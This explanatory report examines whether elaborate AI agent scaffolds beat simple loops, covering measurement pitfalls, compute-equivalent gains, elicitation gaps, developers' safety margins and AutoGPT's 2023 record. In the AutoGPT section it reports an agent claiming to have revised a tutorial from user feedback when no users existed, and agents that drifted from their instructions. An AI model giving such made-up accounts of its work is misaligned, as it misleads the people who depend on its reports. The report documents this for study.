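# Evidence on whether elaborate agent scaffolds improve on simple baselines

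## What a scaffold is and how its contribution is measured

An agent scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around a language model that lets the model act. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or run a command, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to carry out these actions and put the results into the next prompt. A model and a scaffold together make an agent, a system that works on a task over many steps and chooses each step based on the result of the last one.

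Scaffolds come up in debates about AI risk because developers and outside evaluators test a model around the time of its release, with the scaffolds they have then. Some researchers argue that outsiders can later build better scaffolds and raise the same model's abilities far above the tested level. Sceptics reply that elaborate scaffolds have often done no better than a plain loop or a few retries. Both sides have real results to cite, and much of the disagreement arises because those results compare different things.

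### From a model to an agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a small example in its documentation for Claude Code, its programming scaffold. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The scaffold sends the model that request, along with standing instructions and a description of each available tool (running a command, reading a file, editing a file). The model replies with a call to run the test suite. The scaffold runs it, adds the output to the conversation, which shows three failures, and calls the model again. The model replies with calls to read the source file and the test file, and the scaffold adds their contents. On the third turn, the model sends an edit and a call to re-run the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence of plain text. That reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends. On a benchmark,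 a grader would then take the edited code as the submission and run its own tests on it.

Even this plain loop contains decisions that affect a score. The conversation grows with every file and test log, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older history with a summary, which may omit instructions from early in the task. Users can also limit the number of turns. With a limit of two, the run above would have ended before the edit, and a benchmark would have counted it as a failure even if the model could have fixed the bug.

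*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), divides a scaffold's work into six parts. The scaffold turns raw signals such as logs and screenshots into something the model can use, selects what goes into each prompt, runs the loop, carries out actions, which the model can only propose, stores files and history, and checks the results.

The standard simple loop is ReAct, introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). It adds only "thoughts" to acting and observing. A thought is text in which the model reasons about what to do next. It doesn't change the outside world or return a result, but it is added to the context for later steps. ReAct is still in serious use. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) lists it as one of two scaffolds used for most of the time-horizon measurements by METR, a non-profit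 that evaluates AI models.

### What builders add to the loop

An agent running in a simple loop picks one step at a time and can lose track of a long task. The obvious remedy is a planning step. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a version in which the model first writes a plan without access to tools, and the plan then goes into a fresh prompt for execution. Plans can create problems too, as in a run METR describes in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at step four, and submitted it anyway.

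Written reflection is meant to stop an agent from repeating its mistakes. An agent that simply restarts after a failure has no record of the earlier attempt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write a short account of each failure and put the last few accounts into the prompt for the next attempt. A typical failure in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, was an agent that acted as if it held an object it had never picked up. Reflection needs some signal that an attempt has failed, and in ALFWorld a crude rule was enough. The agent reflected if it got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or took more than 30 actions.

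Both of these still follow a single path at a time. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, object that a simple loop ignores the other continuations it could have tried. Their scaffold, LATS, samples several actions from each state, has the model score the results, and returns to the most promising branch. It chooses branches with a rule taken from game-playing programs, which adds a bonus of w√(ln N(p)/N(s)) to a branch's estimated value V. Here N(s) counts visits to the branch, N(p) counts visits to its parent, and w sets the weight on exploring. The bonus leads LATS to revisit a rarely tried branch even if its score is middling. LATS requires a task in which the agent can return to an earlier state, as it easily can with text but cannot after sending an email.

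A rater compares possible actions before any of them is carried out, which takes less compute than trying each one and leaves nothing to undo. In Triframe, METR's other main scaffold, one model call gives strategic advice before every action, several parallel calls propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The agent then carries out only the winning proposal.

Finally, multi-agent systems use several model instances that have separate roles or contexts and pass messages. Starace's version has a planner that splits up the task, an actor that does the pieces, and a rater that sends work back or declares it finished. The usual motives are specialisation and saving space in the main agent's context. A subagent that reads forty files and returns one paragraph adds only that paragraph to the context. The border between multi-agent systems and simple loops is blurry. Claude Code's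 main agent, for example, is a simple loop, but the model can start subagents from within it.

### Why a higher score is ambiguous

Suppose a team adds reflection to a simple loop, and its score on a benchmark of 100 tasks rises from 60% to 66%. That is a rise of six percentage points, or 10% in relative terms. Reflection may not be the cause, because the new version also made more model calls and may have come with a better tool. With only 100 tasks, the difference could also be due to chance.

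Language models are stochastic, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Extra calls therefore solve more tasks than a single call, even if nothing carries over between them. A retry baseline isolates this effect by only calling the same model again when a check fails, with the same spending limit as the scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that accuracy alone cannot identify a better design, since retrying also raises it.

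The original ReAct experiments show how much this can matter. Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B a scaffold with a simple Wikipedia search tool, then removed parts of the scaffold in turn. They tested the model on HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia passages) and FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia).

| Method | Tools | HotpotQA, % correct | FEVER, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
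| One chain of reasoning | No | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority vote over 21 chains | No | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | Yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct (actions and thoughts) | Yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |

Adding thoughts to actions raises scores by about two points. Voting over repeated samples of a chain of reasoning scores about four points higher than a single chain, without tools or a loop. Voting beats ReAct by six points on HotpotQA, and the two are within half a point of each other on FEVER. Hybrids that switched between ReAct and voting did best on both tests, so the loop did contribute something. But someone who had compared ReAct only with a single chain on FEVER would have credited ReAct's design with a gain that voting nearly matched.

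Scaffolds being compared should also have the same tools. Starace planned to compare three scaffolds with identical tools on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that call for web browsing and file reading, but the ReAct scaffold kept a different web browsing tool and had no text editor. The headline result is a 28-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. ReAct scored lowest, so the gap combines the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Starace acknowledges this and says the comparison between the two structured scaffolds avoids the problem. For Opus, those two had nearly the same estimated advantage over ReAct. Scaffold design may still account for most of the 28 points, but that can't be determined from this experiment.

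To show that a scaffold's design improves results, an experimenter has to remove one component and keep everything else the same, which is called ablation. Shinn and colleagues did this well in ALFWorld. Their baseline agent restarted under the same rule as the reflecting agent and skipped only the reflection. The reflecting agent finished 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds, while the baseline stopped improving after the sixth or seventh. The number of attempts therefore cannot explain the gap, although the reflections required some extra model calls.

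Even an ablation can miss the cause of a result if it doesn't vary that factor. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) finds that ReAct's performance in ALFWorld came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks, not from interleaving thoughts with actions.

### Chance

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to estimate how much a score could vary by chance. For a score p on n tasks, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score and is, loosely, the range of plausible true success rates given the result. A score of 60% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%.

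Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks is more precise than this suggests, because they tend to fail on the same hard tasks and the shared difficulty cancels out. Miller's formula for the squared standard error of the difference is SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If r is 0.5, the imaginary team's six-point gain has an interval from about −3 to +15 points, so the true gain could be zero. On 500 tasks, the same gain would have an interval from about 2 to 10 points.

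Real comparisons sometimes use far fewer tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests several scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. Noise from a single trial was 0.133, or two tasks, so the paper presents the numbers as estimates and does not test for significance.

Scores vary between identical runs even on a large benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub, and collected 60,000 runs in all. Scores from identical set-ups differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points from one pass to the next. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help. The gains of two or three points that many papers report from a single pass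 may therefore be noise. Repeated passes can detect small gains, but the number needed rises quickly as the gain shrinks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of this benchmark in which detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 passes and a one-point gain about 36.

### Accuracy against cost

Spending more can raise accuracy, so a fair comparison has to show both cost and accuracy. These are usually plotted with cost on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis and a point for each system. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system is both cheaper and more accurate.

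Starace's results on the easier GAIA questions give a small example. With the planner-then-executor scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.3% at $0.14 per correct answer and GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% at $0.17. Neither beats the other on both accuracy and cost, so both are on the frontier. GPT-5.5 with the planner, actor and rater scored 84.3% at $0.20, which is less accurate and more expensive than the same model with the simpler scaffold, so strictly it is off the frontier. Starace still includes it. The looser rule that Kapoor and colleagues use might allow this, because it counts only significant differences and the accuracy gap is one attempt in 159.

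Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier as a convex curve, because splitting tasks between two systems can reach any point on the straight line between them. A system below the line between two others therefore offers no advantage over mixing those two, even if neither beats it on both measures.

Scaffolds often differ more in cost than in accuracy. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, mostly within the range of chance, while the number of tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill for model use) used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. More elaborate scaffolds do not always use more resources. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace's ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against about 9 for the planner, actor and rater, though the difference in tools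 makes that comparison less clear too.

### Elicitation, and three separate questions

An evaluator's first score may understate what other people could get a model to do. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced. Guidelines from METR (2024) are meant to produce a score that accounts for what people could reach with a plausible amount of post-training enhancement, which is any improvement made after the main training run, such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds or further fine-tuning.

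The guidelines separate spurious failures from real ones. If the scaffold accidentally cuts off the task instructions, or the agent submits without checking its answer when it has plenty of budget left, the evaluator should fix the problem or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point, the failure counts as real, provided the evaluators have seriously tried to fix that kind of failure on a separate set of practice tasks. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet tested whether failures actually fall into these two groups.

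Arguments about scaffolds often conflate three questions. The first is whether a scaffold matters at all, which requires comparing a model with a scaffold to the same model without one. It almost certainly does, since a model with no tools cannot run tests. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed scaffolds on a public leaderboard, note that many of them would have looked far better against a baseline without tool calls. The second question is whether elaborate scaffolds beat simple ones at equal cost, which requires a baseline that is a competent loop with the same tools and budget. The third, which matters most for safety testing, is how much a fixed model gains after its release by any method, including fine-tuning, over what its developer could already get from it on release day.

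A scaffold's contribution can be measured against no scaffold, against a simple scaffold at equal cost, or against what was available when the model was released, and the results can differ widely. If a simple loop available on release day captures nearly all the benefit, the first comparison shows a large gain and the other two show almost none. Published figures often match none of these comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. The difference is not a gain over no scaffold, because both scaffolds supply tools. It is not a gain at equal cost, because cost was not equalised, and it is not a gain since release, because Claude Code was already in use when Opus 4.5 came out.

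## The case that released models gain much from later scaffolding

Later scaffolds may get more out of a released model than its evaluators did. METR (2024) designed an example evaluation of dangerous abilities that a small team could complete in about a month. People may then use the model for years, and far more people than worked on the evaluation will look for ways to improve its performance, even without changing its weights (the numbers set by training).

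These later improvements also take little compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. They put the one-off compute needed for a typical post-training enhancement at less than 1% of that used to train the original model, and many scaffolds need no training. Far more organisations can try to improve a frontier model than the few that can train one, so rules that apply only to large training runs would miss most of this activity.

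### Enhancements measured in training compute

Davidson and colleagues give the claim its best-known numbers. They sort enhancements into five kinds:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the text that goes into the model.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
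- Solution choice enhancements produce several answers and pick one.
- Data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning.

The kinds overlap: LATS, for example, is a scaffold that also chooses among candidate solutions.

Five points on one benchmark may be a bigger advance than five points on another, so raw gains are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues convert them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. For a model trained with compute C and given the enhancement, they estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the enhancement improved performance on that benchmark as much as five times the training compute would have.

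For most estimates, they looked in published papers for a small model that beat a larger one once it had the enhancement, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. They ran no experiments of their own. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. On two sets of maths problems, it improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than scaling the model up to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so training compute is proportional to size, and the gain is about 540/62, or 9.

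| Enhancement | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, % of training compute | Running cost, multiple of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Tool | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1 | 1 |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Tool | over 13 on one question set | 0.01 | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | 0 | 5 to 50 |
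| Chain of thought | Prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
| Tree of Thoughts (search over reasoning steps) | Scaffolding | not enough data | 0 | 100 |
| LATS | Scaffolding | over 10 on one coding benchmark | 0 | 80 |
| Trained verifier picks from 100 answers | Solution choice | over 26 on one maths benchmark | 0.05 | 200 |
| AlphaCode's selection methods | Solution choice | about 6 on one coding benchmark | 0.45 | under 2 |
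| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | Data | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on self-written coding puzzles | Data | over 22 on one coding benchmark | 0.04 | 1 |
| InstructGPT (training on human preferences) | Data | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many benchmarks | 0.31 | 1 |

### One estimate worked through

The LATS figure matters most here because it is the only one in the table for a scaffold. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with a few solved examples in its prompt. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so Davidson and colleagues used common outside estimates of about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Because GPT-3.5 scored higher with a tenth of the estimated compute, they estimated that the gain from LATS was equivalent to more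 than a tenfold increase in training compute.

They then worked out how many model calls this took. LATS sampled five candidates at each step, for up to eight steps, and called the model twice per candidate, once to write it and once to reflect on it. That is up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls, compared with one for a plain answer. GPT-4 was not given that many calls. The estimate shows that GPT-3.5 could do much more than a single answer revealed, but without a retry baseline it does not show whether the tree search was responsible.

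Another result in the same paper suggests that retries could account for much of the gain. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, writes many candidate programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits a handful of the rest. With a million candidates per problem, a 300-million-parameter version beat a 9-billion-parameter version that had a thousand. The larger model took about 100 times more compute to train, so drawing more samples had a compute-equivalent gain of over 100. This gain is ten times the bound for LATS and required no new design, but it took a thousand times as many samples.

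Davidson and colleagues also compared LATS with ReAct, which bears more directly on whether elaborate scaffolds beat simple ones. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 15 points on HotpotQA with plain prompting, so they treated 15 points as equivalent to a factor of 10 in compute. By that measure, the 39-point gap between LATS (71) and ReAct (32) is equivalent to a factor of 10^(39/15), or roughly 400. They call this estimate very uncertain, and it deserves little weight because it extrapolates from two data points to a gap well over twice as large as the one between them, and because the two scaffolds did not use the same amount of inference compute.

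### How much weight the estimates can bear

Davidson and colleagues say they lack high confidence in any single figure but find the estimates informative in aggregate. Many figures are lower bounds, so some true gains may be larger. But most of the problems they list with their method make the estimates too high, and averaging many estimates does not remove a bias they share. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks where their method does well. Google also trained its largest PaLM model too little for its size, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is and inflates the figure for chain of thought. When Davidson and colleagues repeated that estimate with data from newer models, they got much smaller gains.

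A very high figure can also mean that training compute does little to improve scores on a particular benchmark. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a trend line fitted to the results implied that fine-tuning plus majority voting was equivalent to using 1,200,000 times more training compute. The paper describes some of these fitted estimates as implausibly high.

The gains are also often narrow. Toolformer did not significantly improve at translation even though one of its tools was a translator. Ten times more training compute usually improves a model at nearly everything, so an enhancement that gives the same improvement on one benchmark is generally worth less.

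The evidence for scaffolds in particular is thin. Davidson and colleagues explain that the measure does not work for most agent tasks, because a model without tools cannot do them at all, however much extra training it gets. They suggest comparing different scaffolds on the same agent benchmark instead, and note that in 2023 there was little data for this.

The largest gains come from fine-tuning, much of it done by the companies that had built the models. OpenAI made InstructGPT from its own GPT-3, and Google fine-tuned PaLM on scientific text. Training on human preferences was already standard practice when Davidson and colleagues wrote. A model released now has had this training before its first safety test, so nobody can get the same gain again after release. The paper is good evidence that models from 2020 to 2023 had a lot of untapped ability, but much weaker evidence that today's models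 do, or that scaffolds would be the way to reach it.

Later researchers have tested the claim more directly. In 2024, METR measured how several enhancements affected performance on agent tasks, and experiments such as Starace's change the scaffold while holding the model fixed. Starace also cites a forecast by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. This large gap did not necessarily arise after the model's release.

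### Forecasting the gains

Safety evaluators need to know how quickly such gains will build up, which they can't learn from a list of past techniques. Eli and Joel, researchers working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to extend Davidson and colleagues' data into a trend over time. They were mainly concerned with models whose weights are public, stolen or leaked, because other people can keep improving those indefinitely.

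Davidson and colleagues made only very rough estimates and concluded mainly that the existing data could not support a forecast. They wanted experiments on how well enhancements combine, and tests on tasks close to the dangerous abilities instead of averages over general benchmarks. Any forecast depends heavily on how enhancements combine. If three enhancements, each equivalent to 5 times more training, multiplied together, a model would gain as much as from 125 times more training. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several enhancements target the same task, but they found few studies that could settle the question.

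### The overhang argument

In online debates in 2025, some people argued for a broader version of the claim and called the untapped ability an "AI overhang". Their first example was GPT-3, most of whose now familiar abilities were unknown at its release. Companies put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the last one, so on this view each generation has abilities that nobody has found. Safety rules that apply once a model reaches a certain level of ability would then take effect too late, because the model would have passed that level some time before a test showed it.

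Critics replied that the developers had been closing this gap themselves. Companies now train models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This brings out much of the ability that outsiders once had to draw out with prompts and scaffolds. The critics cited METR's work on OpenAI's models, where the gains from better scaffolding were small compared with those from OpenAI's own further training.

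This is a good reply to the claim about scaffolds, but it implies that the claim about overhang is partly right. If further training raised the models' abilities that much, the ability was in some sense within reach beforehand, and some of the critics accepted that the arrival of reasoning models had revealed such an overhang. An outsider can write a scaffold for any model available through a paid interface, but training on OpenAI's scale requires the weights and a great deal of computing power. Outsiders may therefore be unable to exploit most of the overhang in a closed model, though a well-funded group could try to do so with a model whose weights are public.

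The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. Critics asked for examples of useful tasks that current models fail at but could do with better scaffolding. Defenders answered that people three years earlier could not have listed today's techniques either, so a failure to think of examples proves little. That is a fair point, but it could be made about any model at any time, and it doesn't show how much capability is still untapped.

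The critics allowed for exceptions. Developers have put much less work into tasks such as running a small business or operating a graphical browser than into coding, and models may improve more on those tasks. Spending very heavily on each task might also help. One critic guessed that this could provide abilities 6 to 12 months early, though at a price that would make them impractical for most uses.

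### Safety margins

If a test result is likely to understate what a model will later do, a developer can allow for this by acting before the score reaches the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues call this margin a safety buffer.

In METR's example protocol, the evaluator measures the model's ability, adjusts the score upwards for further training or elicitation that may follow, and compares the adjusted score with a threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the decision the evaluation informs. For example, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to consider what fine-tuning other people might do.

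Under the protocol's scoring, a modest improvement in success rates can double a model's time horizon. METR sorts tasks into levels, where level 0 tasks take a person 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks take 4 to 16 minutes, and so on by factors of four. The model's success rates at each level add up to a total L, which converts into a time horizon of 4^L/60 hours. (METR has since moved to a definition based on a 50% success rate.) In one of the protocol's examples, success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on levels 0 to 4 add up to 3.34, for a horizon of 1.7 hours. If a later scaffold raised the last two rates to 80% and 30%, L would rise by half a level to 3.84, and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours.

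METR offered a deliberately low threshold rather than saying how large the adjustment should be. It considered a substantial risk of catastrophe from autonomous AI unlikely if the measured horizon is under an hour, even after a fourfold increase in training. Current models passed that threshold long ago, so developers can no longer rely on it.

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between the tested model and the level of concern. Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest that one good enhancement could use up that buffer on a particular benchmark. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. Some evaluations had also left out basic elicitation, such as chain-of-thought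 prompting or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. Under its new rules, evaluators were to match the effort they expected from potential attackers and estimate informally how later research would change the results. The company also committed to comprehensive new assessments after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, or sooner if training compute had grown enough. Evaluators could count a model as safely below a threshold only if they judged it unlikely to reach that threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements".

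The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets no margin for later enhancements. It requires a risk report every three to six months that covers every publicly deployed model, however old. This answers part of the original worry, since the developer no longer assesses a model only once. Reassessment helps only while the developer can respond by restricting or withdrawing the model, and nobody can withdraw weights that are already public or stolen.

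OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in 2025, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, according to the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The commentary objects that a lower bound is the wrong result for a safety test, whose purpose is to establish what a model cannot do. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model. Because OpenAI acts on abilities it cannot rule out, without waiting for a test to demonstrate them, its approach has some of the effect of a safety margin.

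Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) came closest to METR's design. The company aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its early-warning tests were meant to leave a buffer before a model reached a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) still describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its risk assessment, and in April 2026 it added another class of capability levels to track.

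### How far published tests lag behind

A similar problem arises with academic papers, from which policymakers and the public often learn what AI can do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to sort through 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They could read the full text of only 4,766 and relied on titles and abstracts for the rest.

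For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and puts GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

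The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18% of the full-text papers state when the tests took place. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points if they assume no delay between testing and publication, and 3.83 if they assume a year. In the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with a score on the index, the gap is 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure.

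The index also measures which model a researcher chose, not how well they elicited it. A paper that tests GPT-4o in 2026 has a large gap however good its scaffold is. The audit mostly finds that papers don't report how they elicited the model. Among full-text papers, 5.6% of those on models that can use tools report whether the model had access to tools, and 21% of those on reasoning models report whether reasoning was switched on.

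Gringras and Salahshoor try to show how the effects of weak elicitation add up, using SWE-bench Verified. They start from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and apply nine successive downgrades, such as less reasoning, a cheaper model and a simpler scaffold, until the score falls to 9.9%. The scaffold step nearly halves the score, but it also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the drop is due to the model. Six of the nine steps are estimates interpolated from other comparisons, and they present the exercise as an illustration.

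The audit gives good reason to distrust old papers as a guide to current AI. It is less relevant to safety testing, where developers test their newest models, and it cannot show how much any one model gained after release.

### What the position predicts

If the worried position is right, a model should do much better when retested a year or two after release with the best scaffolds then available. A more demanding version of this test, from the overhang debate, is whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's level with everything people have since learned about elicitation. The worried position doesn't require older models to catch up completely, only to gain enough to change a safety decision.

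The gain should also exceed what retries would have achieved on release day. A scaffold can be dangerous without winning at equal cost, because an attacker may be willing to pay 80 times more per task. But a developer can pay for retries too, so if retries account for most of the improvement, a careful evaluation could have measured the improvement before release, which would weaken the case for a large extra margin.

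Improvements found on public benchmarks should carry over to held-out tasks, especially those that resemble real threats. Several enhancements combined should clearly outperform the best one alone. If the gains level off quickly, a modest margin would be enough.

The two sides make opposite predictions about how the gains from scaffolding will change as models improve. Davidson and colleagues observed that larger models often gained more from enhancements, and expected new enhancements to become available as models grew. If the critics are right that developers' training now gives models the abilities scaffolds would otherwise add, the gains should shrink from one generation to the next, and fastest in coding, where developers train their models most heavily.

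## The sceptical case and the record of AutoGPT

The sceptical position combines three claims, and any one of them could be true without the others.

The most modest sceptical claim is that elaborate scaffolds rarely beat simple ones at equal cost. Sceptics accept that a scaffold with planning, reflection or several agents often outscores a single pass through a simple loop, but they attribute the advantage to extra model calls, which a simple baseline that retries could use just as well. Kapoor and colleagues make a version of this argument, and if it is right, builders of elaborate scaffolds are wasting money.

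Sceptics also claim that gains on leaderboards (public rankings of systems on a benchmark) do not carry over to other tasks. A team that adjusts its scaffold until the score rises may only be fitting it to that benchmark's quirks. Much of the published evidence for large gains from scaffolding, such as the LATS result on HumanEval, comes from single benchmarks.

The boldest sceptical claim is that agents improve because developers train better models, and that a clever scaffold mostly supplies something the next model will do unaided. This is the biggest challenge to the worried position, which is about how much an old model can improve while its weights stay the same. But the claim could be true of the field as a whole even if an old model can still improve a good deal, for instance through fine-tuning.

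The original example in the sceptical case is AutoGPT, a scaffold that became famous in spring 2023 and then disappointed most people who tried it.

### The promise

Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. GitHub users give a star to projects they like. AutoGPT collected 44,000 stars in seven days, according to Xiao's (2023) critical post *Auto-GPT Unmasked*. New Atlas' *The insane promise* reported that it had more than 100,000 within a few weeks.

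The attraction was that a user could give the program a goal and leave it to work. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) gave the examples of planning and running a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or setting up and running a content marketing business. BabyAGI, a similar program, was created by Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle who wondered whether GPT-4 could run a start-up by itself. Nakajima cut the program to 105 lines of code before posting it, according to Fast Company Middle East.

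Some experts thought the scaffolds might matter more than the models inside them. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that language models were "quite limited" but that agents built on them were "potentially much more powerful". The essay *On AutoGPT* argued in favour of the early experiments because people were clearly going to wrap code around models to turn them into agents, and it was better for this to happen early than to let an "agent overhang" build up.

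The demonstrations that spread on Twitter were less impressive. New Atlas found that one supposedly complete website was a contact form on a coloured background. Joshua Browder, the chief executive of the consumer-rights company DoNotPay, gave AutoGPT access to his finances and reported savings of $217.85, but New Atlas suspected that DoNotPay's own software was mostly responsible. Chatterjee's *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* quotes Aleksa Gordic, a former DeepMind researcher, who called AutoGPT exciting but complained that some promoters were hyping it so hard that they were "basically lying".

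### How the program worked

The user named the agent, gave it a role and listed up to five goals. AutoGPT then repeated four steps:

1. It sent the model the role, the goals, a list of available commands and relevant records of earlier steps.
2. The model replied with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work and one command to run next.
3. The user approved the command, unless they had already approved a number of steps in advance.
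4. AutoGPT ran the command, stored the result and went back to the first step.

Xiao prints one such step from an agent whose goal was to build a to-do-list website with Vue, a programming framework. The model proposed checking for a newer version of Vue, gave its reasons, wrote a three-line plan, put "None" under criticism, and issued a command to search Google. Other commands let the model read and write files, execute code and generate images. It could also start other agents and delegate parts of the task to them, though only one at a time.

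AutoGPT was built around the same simple loop that Claude Code uses today. It added a plan that the model rewrote at every step, routine self-criticism, long-term memory and sub-agents, so it had most of the components that later scaffolds added.

AutoGPT's memory relied on a vector database, which stores each record as a list of numbers and retrieves the records most similar to the current situation. Xiao thought this was overkill because the search would be fast without it. Few runs would ever produce more than 10,000 records, and a program can compare a new record with all of those in under a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds.

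BabyAGI was built around a task list. The user supplied an objective and a first task, and the program worked through the list, adding new tasks and reordering the rest as it went. Nakajima's original version only wrote text about each task, but other developers soon built versions that took actions on the internet.

### How it failed in use

Loops were the most common complaint. New Atlas asked AutoGPT to find campfire songs and prepare sheets with lyrics and chords. It produced five songs, then started again for no clear reason and spent ten or more steps browsing music websites without adding anything. An agent meant to find technology news got stuck in repeated Google searches almost immediately, and one meant to manage social media did the same after writing one bland strategy document. One user quoted by Chatterjee said that AutoGPT had completed none of their tasks, and others said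 that it had looped all night.

The agents also lost track of their instructions. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware asked for a three-page website for an imaginary design company, including a privacy policy stating that the company collected no user data. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, AutoGPT produced three pages, but the privacy policy said the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. In another session, AutoGPT said it would test a Windows tutorial on a group of users. About ten seconds later, it reported having improved the text based on their feedback, although there were no users. When asked for five tutorials, BabyAGI wrote the first one on its list, then replaced the list and started again at number one.

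These failures show why the self-criticism helped little. In the Reflexion experiments, a fixed rule signalled to the agent when an attempt had failed. AutoGPT had no such check for most tasks. The model that had made a mistake also judged whether the result was good enough, and AutoGPT put that judgment into the next prompt as if it were a fact.

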